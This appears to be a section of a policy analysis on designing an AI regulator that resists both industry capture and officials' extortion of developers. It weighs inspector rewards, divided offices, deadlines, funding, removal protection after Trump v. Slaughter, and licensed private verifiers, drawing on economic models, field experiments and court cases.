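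Weak rules are not always evidence of capture. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for one technology tend to favour large incumbents, who help to write them, and that courts can deal with most new harms under general law. If he is right, legislators who narrowed SB 1047 may have prevented capture. His argument is strongest for harms like fraud and defamation, where a court can compensate the victim afterwards, and weaker for a catastrophe that could kill many people or bankrupt the developer. Anthropic conceded in its 2024 letter that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage such risks, even as it asked for less state control.

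Heavy spending may also have increased support for regulation. It prompted the founding of Public First, which gave supporters of stricter rules far more money than they had in 2024. In May 2026, Fortune found support for regulating AI on both the left and the right, including among Trump's supporters. Fears about jobs and data centres probably explain more of this support than anger at super PACs does. A pollster could test the effect of the spending by telling half of a random sample who is paying for the campaign against AI rules, then checking whether that half supports the rules more than the other half does.

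## Designing an oversight body that resists both dangers

A regulator that can delay products, demand documents and impose heavy fines is harder for a rich industry to pressure, but its officials also have more ways to threaten companies. Some features of an agency's design reduce one danger and increase the other, while a few reduce both.

### Rewarding inspectors

Governments sometimes pay inspectors for the violations they report, to discourage them from taking bribes. *Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2010) showed that this can encourage extortion. A police officer who earns a bonus for catching drivers who run red lights has less reason to let one go for cash. But he can also demand cash from a driver who stopped at the light, and she has reason to pay because he would earn the bonus by falsely reporting her.

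*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008), their earlier draft, sets out the model in full. An employer can't see how hard a worker tries, so it sends an inspector when output is poor. The inspector may find proof that the worker worked, proof that he didn't, or nothing conclusive. She can hide evidence on her own but needs the worker's help to forge it.

Suppose the worker gets $100 if the inspector reports proof that he worked, and nothing otherwise. If the inspector finds nothing conclusive, he will offer her a share of the $100 to forge the proof. The employer can prevent this by paying her $100 whenever she reports that she found nothing. But then an inspector who does have proof that he worked earns $100 by hiding it and nothing by reporting it, so she can demand his whole $100. Paying her another $100 for a favourable report doesn't help, because the two of them could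 then share $200 by forging one, which is more than the $100 she gets for reporting that she found nothing.

The employer could stop both kinds of corruption by paying the worker the same amount whether or not the inspector finds proof of work, but this would waste much of what the inspector learns. Khalil and colleagues find that it is cheaper to tolerate some bribery. If a worker without proof has to pay $40 for a forged report, he keeps $60, while a worker with proof keeps $100, so the bribe acts as a fine. Extortion has no such benefit, because it takes money from a worker who did what the employer wanted.

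This tolerance of bribery is a poor guide for AI safety. In the model, a forged report costs the employer only money, whereas a forged safety report could let a dangerous AI model reach the public. The result also depends on the absence of an honest outside enforcer. Khalil and colleagues note that Polinsky and Shavell (2001) assumed such an enforcer and found that it can be better to deter bribery and tolerate extortion if innocent people are rarely in a position to be framed.

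The conflict disappears when nobody can forge the evidence, even with the other side's help, because the employer then doesn't need to reward an inspector for finding nothing. A camera at a traffic light protects an honest driver from a false accusation and makes it harder for a guilty one to escape with a bribe. An AI regulator could similarly keep a sealed copy of the model it tested, along with the questions and all the answers, so that another laboratory could repeat the test. Tests for new dangers will always involve some judgement, so the regulator can reduce the conflict but not eliminate it.

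### Dividing powers

Another remedy for capture is to split the regulator's work. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can limit each one's discretion. If one office tests a model and another decides whether it can be released, a developer that wants a dangerous model approved may have to win over both.

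A developer that wants a safe model approved may also have to pay both. Olken and Barron (2007), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied a similar problem among Indonesian truck drivers, who had to pass many checkpoints run by police and soldiers. Observers rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, which came to about $40 a trip, or 13 percent of the trip's total cost. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* adds that officers mentioned a violation in only 24 of 5,387 transactions, so the payments were much closer to extortion than to bribery.

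During the study, a peace agreement removed many checkpoints from one of the two provinces on the route. Officers in the other province responded by charging more. When the number of checkpoints on a route fell by 10 percent, the average payment rose by roughly 6 to 9 percent, so drivers paid slightly less in total. Each officer had set his own price without caring how much it reduced what the others could collect. Adding independent offices with the power to stop a model would probably do the reverse and raise the total paid.

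The officers nearest the end of the journey collected the most, and they charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo. A developer that has already spent months passing every other test is similarly vulnerable to the last office whose approval it needs.

Extortion becomes much harder if an applicant can get the same permit from any of several offices, because it can go to another if one demands too much. In theory, competition could push bribes down to zero. But the offices may also compete by ignoring violations. The number of Indonesian districts almost doubled between 2000 and 2008, and the head of each could take bribes to allow illegal logging. Olken reports that each extra district in a province increased deforestation by about 4 percent at first and by more than 8 percent when the effects over the next three years are included.

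An AI regulator could therefore have one office test models and give another the sole power to approve or block their release. The testers could not extort money by delaying their work if the decision had to go ahead on a fixed date. The deciding office would find it hard to approve a dangerous model if the testers had already published their results.

### Letting the payer go free

Where the law punishes both sides of a bribe, a company that gives in to extortion has a reason to keep quiet about it. In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then an economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed that when someone pays a bribe for a service they are already entitled to, only the official should be punished and the payer should get the money back. Basu expected more people to report demands and fewer officials to make them.

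*Letting the briber go free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea with 360 students in Hyderabad. Half played officials and half played citizens, each in a single round for real money. If the official provided the service without asking for a bribe, both players received 500 rupees. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. A citizen who refused was left with 50 rupees. If the citizen paid, the official had a 5 percent chance of being caught, or 40 percent if the citizen reported him.

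Under the ordinary rule, both players lost money if the bribe was exposed. A citizen who paid a 150-rupee bribe and reported it could expect to end up 35 rupees worse off than one who kept quiet. Under Basu's rule, she could expect to end up 52.5 rupees better off.

The 2013 working version of the paper reports that the share of citizens who paid and then reported the demand rose from 25 to 59 percent. The share of officials demanding bribes fell from 38 percent (17 of 45) in one group to 24 percent (11 of 45) in the other, a gap that would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The effect on reporting is therefore much better established than the effect on demands.

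In a third group, an official who had escaped conviction could pay 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who reported him. Forty-four percent of officials did so, even though they gained nothing from it, and the share demanding bribes went back up to 38 percent. In a fourth group, officials could retaliate and citizens got no refund. Citizens reported bribes about as rarely as under the ordinary rule, although only 27 percent of officials demanded one.

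AI companies have more to fear from retaliation than these students did. Nvidia must keep seeking export licences from the same administration, so immunity for past payments might not have persuaded it to report a demand. A company might be more willing to report if a different office then took over all its pending applications.

Immunity could also make it safer to buy favours. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu in which punishing only the official led to more bribery, because the payers wanted something they weren't entitled to. Immunity should therefore cover only companies that pay for treatment they are due and report the demand promptly. This raises the baseline problem again, since investigators could usually tell what treatment a company was due only if the agency had published its criteria beforehand.

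### A licensing office with a deadline

Suppose a company needs a licence to release a model that will earn $10 million a day. If the licensing office can hold the model for 30 days without giving a reason, it can threaten the company with a loss of up to $300 million. A binding limit of five days cuts that to $50 million.

The deadline does not deter bribes. If lenient treatment would save the developer $80 million in testing and security costs, the developer would pay up to that much for it whether the office had five days or 30.

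The deadline could make bribery easier if the licence is granted automatically once time runs out, because a corrupt official could ignore the file instead of signing a false approval. Suppose he would want at least $10 million to risk signing but only $2 million to miss a deadline, which he could blame on his workload. The developer would still save $80 million, and the smallest bribe the official would accept would fall by four-fifths.

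An overdue file should therefore go to a second office, chosen by lot, which would have its own five days to decide. If that office also ran late, a judge could order it to decide. The developer could no longer get a licence by paying one official to do nothing. But two slow offices could together cost an honest developer $100 million, although neither could threaten more than $50 million on its own.

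This still leaves the official who approves a dangerous model on time. An independent laboratory could deal with him by re-testing one approved model in four, chosen at random. Suppose a developer that fails the re-test must pay the $80 million it avoided and a penalty of F million dollars. What it can expect to gain from lenient treatment, in millions, is then

80 − ¼(80 + F).

This is zero when F is 240, so a $240 million penalty would make the bribe worthless.

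But the laboratory could now threaten an honest developer with a false result that would cost the developer $320 million, more than the original 30-day hold would. The rule works only if the evidence is hard to fake. If the developer can have the test repeated elsewhere, and a false failure has only a 5 percent chance of surviving, the expected loss from the threat falls to $16 million.

| Rule | Largest threat by one office | Value of lenient treatment |
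|---|---|---|
| A hold of up to 30 days | $300 million | $80 million |
| Five days, then automatic approval | $50 million | $80 million, for a smaller bribe |
| Five days, then a second office | $50 million | $80 million, but an official has to sign for it |
| The same, with random re-tests that others can repeat | $50 million from delay or $16 million from a false result | Nothing |

These figures leave out the harm to the public. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, re-testing it after release would be too late, so the second laboratory would have to test it before release. Five days may also be too short for a serious examination. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other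 times. The FDA disputed the data, but hurried reviewers could plausibly miss problems.

A longer review need not give officials more leverage over firms, as long as the law fixes its length. If every model had to wait exactly 30 days, the wait would be expensive, but no official could sell a shorter one or threaten a longer one. The law would also have to limit officials' power to restart the clock by declaring an application incomplete.

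### Funding and boards

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. Proof would require a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intended and caused the move. The same standard would be sensible for alleged shakedowns. Carpenter and Moss also regard capture as a matter of degree that good design can limit.

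In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argues that lawyers pay too much attention to whether a president can fire an agency's leaders. Funding, staff members' later jobs and other agencies' power to interfere can matter as much. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of her examples, had several members who were protected from removal, but its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 by 2007. An industry that disliked the commission's work therefore had little need to corrupt its members.

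**Fixed-formula funding** protects an agency from being starved of money in this way. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from the Federal Reserve's income, up to a fixed share of the Fed's operating costs, so legislators could not use an annual budget vote to demand favours for a bank. But Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent in 2025. A formula also cannot protect an agency from its own head, and the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, had by then declined to draw more money.

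An oversight agency's incentives also depend on where its money comes from. An agency that keeps the fines it collects gains from finding violations, like an officer paid a bonus for each one, so fines should go to the treasury. Fees from a handful of AI developers would make the agency's budget depend on the companies it oversees. A small levy on a much larger group, such as all big buyers of computing power, would reduce that dependence.

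**A board with several members** is harder to corrupt in either direction, because one member can rarely deliver an approval or carry out a threat alone. A member from the minority party can also publish a dissent. But a board can stop working. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, split between the parties, and needs four votes to act. That makes it hard for one party to use the commission against the other, but it often deadlocks. It also lost its quorum in 2019 and 2025 because too many seats were empty.

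### Protection from removal after Trump v. Slaughter

An agency head who can't be fired at will can refuse when a president asks for gentle treatment of a donor or harsh treatment of a critic. Congress can probably no longer give the heads of most federal agencies that protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Trump had fired its two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such firings.

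The majority held that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to voters. It added that protection from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Both are fair objections to relying on removal protection to prevent shakedowns. A committee chair who controls an agency's budget can pressure it on a donor's behalf, and an agency head who can't be fired over a policy disagreement can run a shakedown of his own until someone proves misconduct.

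An AI regulator probably can't rely on the one clear exception, which covers the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court ruled in favour of a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and emphasises that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

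The decision may also affect ordinary inspectors. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. The Congressional Research Service considers their status unsettled. An inspector who could lose her job for refusing an improper order would be less useful against either danger.

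Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. But a president who can fire the minority's members can also leave their seats empty. If that left a licensing board without a quorum, new models would either all be held up or all be approved automatically, and the law would have to specify which in advance.

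Another option is a body without executive power. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power, and did not define the limits of that power. But it held that agencies exercise it when they issue binding rules, decide cases or sue private parties. A body that only tested models and published the results would therefore have a better claim to protection than one that issued licences. It would also have fewer ways to threaten companies, though a false report could still do serious damage. State regulators are a further option, since the decision concerns the president's control of federal officials.

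### Rules for individual decisions

**Published criteria** limit what officials can sell and what they can withhold. They also let a court or a journalist compare what a company received with what it was due. Medicare's price negotiations followed published criteria, so they left less room for private bargaining than the 2025 drug agreements did. But a company can also capture the criteria. Commonwealth Edison's executives arranged jobs for Michael Madigan's associates partly because they wanted a formula to replace the regulator's judgement.

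**Contact logs** would record every meeting or call between a company and an official, including White House staff, and who asked for it. They would help show who started an exchange, but only if officials filled them in at the time, because later accounts can be inaccurate. Olken and Barron found that truck drivers interviewed after their trips reported paying more than twice as much as observers had seen other drivers pay around the same time. People could still avoid leaving a record, as FirstEnergy's lobbyist did when he carried drafts by hand, but concealing a meeting that the law required them to record would itself be evidence.

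**Limits on moving between agency and industry** address the risk that companies will reward officials with jobs. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill. That counts against simple capture, but an official who builds a reputation for toughness so he can later sell companies his protection is doing something closer to extortion.

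A waiting period of a year or two would weaken both incentives. It would also deter some of the engineers an AI regulator needs, who could earn far more at the companies. The agency could offer higher pay and apply the strictest limits to people who decide individual cases. In Illinois most of the jobs went to Madigan's friends, so a limit that covers only the official is easy to avoid.

**A ban on case-by-case payments** is the most direct defence against shakedowns, and it also stops companies from openly buying exceptions. Officials can easily avoid a narrow ban. Charging for export licences is already banned, for example, but the Trump administration turned to a tariff after Nvidia's lawyer objected to a fee. A better law would cover anything of value that a company provides in connection with a decision about that company, including shares and gifts to officials' projects. It should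 also let rivals sue, because a company that has paid for a licence is unlikely to challenge the payment.

### Courts and outsiders

**Court review** can correct both a bribed approval and an extortionate refusal, but only if someone with the right to sue knows about it. It works best when it is fast. If a judge takes 30 days to lift an improper hold in the licensing example, the developer loses $300 million even if it wins, so it might prefer to pay. Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific regulation, points out that court review can also push agencies toward less transparent methods, which are better suited to shakedowns. As formal rule-making has become slower and riskier in court, agencies have turned to guidance documents and informal enforcement.

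**The First Amendment** limits one kind of informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the National Rifle Association (NRA) that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. The NRA alleged that she told Lloyd's of London executives that her department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks guidance letters encouraging them to review their ties with such groups.

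The Court unanimously held that officials may criticise a group and enforce the law against it, but may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. It found that Vullo's alleged words to Lloyd's could be coercive "whether seen as a threat or as an inducement", and that the violations in the NRA's insurance programmes did not excuse her alleged conduct. This largely avoids the baseline problem, because an official who offers to overlook a real violation can still be acting unlawfully.

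The protection has limits. The Court decided only whether the NRA's allegations, if true, stated a valid claim. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. The rule covers pressure aimed at speech, so it may not apply to a demand for shares or a percentage of sales. It gave Anthropic a basis for arguing that the Pentagon had punished it for its views on AI safety, but the courts have split on that claim. The rule also does not prevent a company from capturing its regulator.

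**Public-interest participants** are Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's proposed remedy for regulatory capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A citizens' group would get the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take violators to court. Other groups could compete to replace it, so a company could not escape oversight by capturing one group. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, modelled a related idea, a hearing where watchdog groups can try to change a proposed rule when the regulator sides with industry. The benefit depends partly on how effective the groups are. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz reports some evidence that giving consumer representatives a formal role has helped in insurance regulation.

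Such a group could also witness or expose an official's demand for money, unless it was allied with him. But a group with the right to block a licence could start demanding payments itself. To prevent this, the law could let the group sue to change the decision but forbid it to accept money in a settlement. Opposition from such groups might also lead AI firms to give more to politicians, since electric utilities gave more when more organised groups opposed them at hearings.

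### Proposals for a federal regulator

In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. Mandatory government testing would make it harder for a company to rely on a friendly auditor. But the president can fire the secretary of energy, so the bill would provide little protection against a White House that wanted to trade approvals for something else.

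A fine of $1 million a day would not deter the developer in the licensing example, which could release its model, pay the fine and still earn $9 million a day. A much larger fine would deter it, but officials who could choose the amount could also threaten companies with a ruinous one. A fine set at a fixed percentage of the model's revenue would deter large companies without letting officials choose the amount.

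Under the 90-day access proposal that Lawfare examined, permission to skip the whole wait would be worth $900 million to the same developer. If officials can grant that permission, they have something very valuable to sell. A rule without exceptions would avoid this problem but would delay useful and harmless models, including ones that fix security flaws. Congress could list the exceptions in the law and let the testing laboratory decide whether a model qualifies.

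How often companies need permission also matters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that developers now update their models almost weekly. A body that licensed every version would have about fifty chances a year to delay each developer. Ball would rather oversee a company's safety practices as a whole. That would give officials fewer opportunities to interfere with a release, but it would make the power to withdraw a company's approval far more valuable to an official willing to sell decisions or threaten companies.

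The best arrangement after Slaughter may be to divide the work within the federal government. A testing body without enforcement powers would examine models and publish repeatable results on a fixed schedule. A separate board would apply published criteria to those results, and courts would hear urgent appeals. The president could still fire the board's members, but he could not easily hide that the board had ignored the test results. This would not prevent a determined president from punishing a company through export controls or military contracts, which would be outside any AI regulator's authority.

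### Licensed private verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI and would be a poor choice politically as well as practically. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use, and those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

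Competition protects developers well against a verifier that demands money, because they can switch to another or leave the scheme. Khalil and colleagues found that extortion becomes less serious when its target has better alternatives. It is also harder for one official to stop a release if no central office has to approve it.

The danger of capture is greater. A verifier that loses customers by being strict has a reason to be lenient, like the Indonesian district heads who competed to permit logging. The auditors under the White House Accord have a similar incentive, since the companies hire them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the verifiers. But companies could lobby the government to tolerate lax verifiers, so the risk of capture would shift to the government.

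Extortion would also remain a problem with private verifiers. An official who can close a verifier can pressure it to reject a particular developer without contacting the developer. Vullo allegedly used insurers against the NRA in much this way. Calling the verifiers private may not remove them from presidential control, either. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees company auditors as part of the government for constitutional purposes, though Congress had set it up as a private corporation.

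An experiment in India suggests how to make private verifiers more honest. Industrial plants in Gujarat had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants reduced their emissions. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, this is some of the strongest evidence for any feature discussed here. The results support private verification but not Ball's idea that developers should choose their verifier.

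Random assignment would weaken developers' protection against extortion, since they could no longer drop a verifier that demanded money. Developers could instead have the right to one replacement, also chosen by lot, with the first verifier's findings passed on to the second. The effect might also be smaller for AI, because judgements about a new AI model are harder to repeat than measurements of smoke.

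Paying verifiers by results also has problems. Before Ball's paper, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed a similar market in private AI regulators, which Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). Bova and colleagues warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would learn to behave well only when regulators were looking hard, which would discourage regulators from developing better methods. They recommended paying every regulator unless it missed something it should have found. Khalil and colleagues' model gives another reason to avoid bounties, since a verifier paid for each failure could threaten to fail an honest developer.

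Dickinson would reject both Ball's scheme and a federal regulator. He argues that general laws, applied by courts to everyone, give officials less opportunity for biased enforcement than rules written for one industry. This helps against both dangers because there is no AI licence to buy or withhold. But Ball's scheme would shield certified developers from some of the lawsuits that Dickinson's approach depends on. If a certified developer's model helped a criminal cause $500 million in damage, the victims might be able to sue only the criminal. This protection is easier to justify if developers lose it when they conceal test results or ignore their verifier's instructions.

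### How the features compare

| Feature | Effect on capture | Effect on shakedowns | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for violations found | Reduces bribery | Makes threats more profitable | Moderate: a formal model that fits common sense |
| Tests that others can repeat | Makes false approvals easier to expose | Makes false accusations easier to disprove | Moderate: a model, with few direct tests |
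| Several offices that must all approve | Gives a company more people to win over | Adds a separate toll for each | Strong on tolls, from field data; capture benefit rests on a model |
| Binding deadline | None, or harmful if approval is automatic | Limits the value of delay | Weak: arithmetic, and disputed data on rushed drug reviews |
| Second office for overdue files | Stops officials from selling inaction | Limits each office's threat but can prolong the wait | Weak: no direct test |
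| Immunity for companies that report demands | Can make it safer to buy favours | Encourages reporting unless officials can retaliate | Moderate: a laboratory experiment with students |
| Fixed-formula funding | Protects against budget cuts | Weakens legislators' hold, if the agency can't keep fines | Moderate: agency histories |
| Multi-member board | Requires influence over a majority | Requires several members to carry out a threat | Mixed: deadlocks and lost quorums at the FEC |
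| Protection from removal | Shields leaders from donors' allies in the White House | Limits presidents but can shelter a bad official | Mixed, and largely unavailable to federal regulators since June 2026 |
| Published criteria | Limits favours, unless industry writes the criteria | Gives companies a baseline to defend | Moderate: case histories |
| Contact logs | Exposes meetings | Shows who made the first approach | Weak: people can evade them |
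| Limits on later jobs | Weakens one form of payment | Removes some of the reward for threats | Mixed: studies of two agencies point in different directions |
| Ban on case-by-case payments | Stops the open sale of exceptions | Removes the most direct way to collect | Weak: officials got around a narrow ban |
| Fast court review | Can overturn a corrupt approval | Can end an improper hold | Moderate: many cases, but no comparison with slower review |
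| Public-interest participants | Adds a watchdog | Adds a witness, and possibly another party to pay off | Some evidence from insurance regulation |
| First Amendment limit on coercion | None | Restricts threats aimed at speech | Strong as law, weak as a deterrent |
| Verifiers that developers choose | Encourages leniency | Lets developers walk away | Strong on leniency, from India and Indonesia |
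| Verifiers assigned by lot and paid centrally | Improves honesty | Makes it harder to walk away | Strong on honesty, from a field experiment on pollution |
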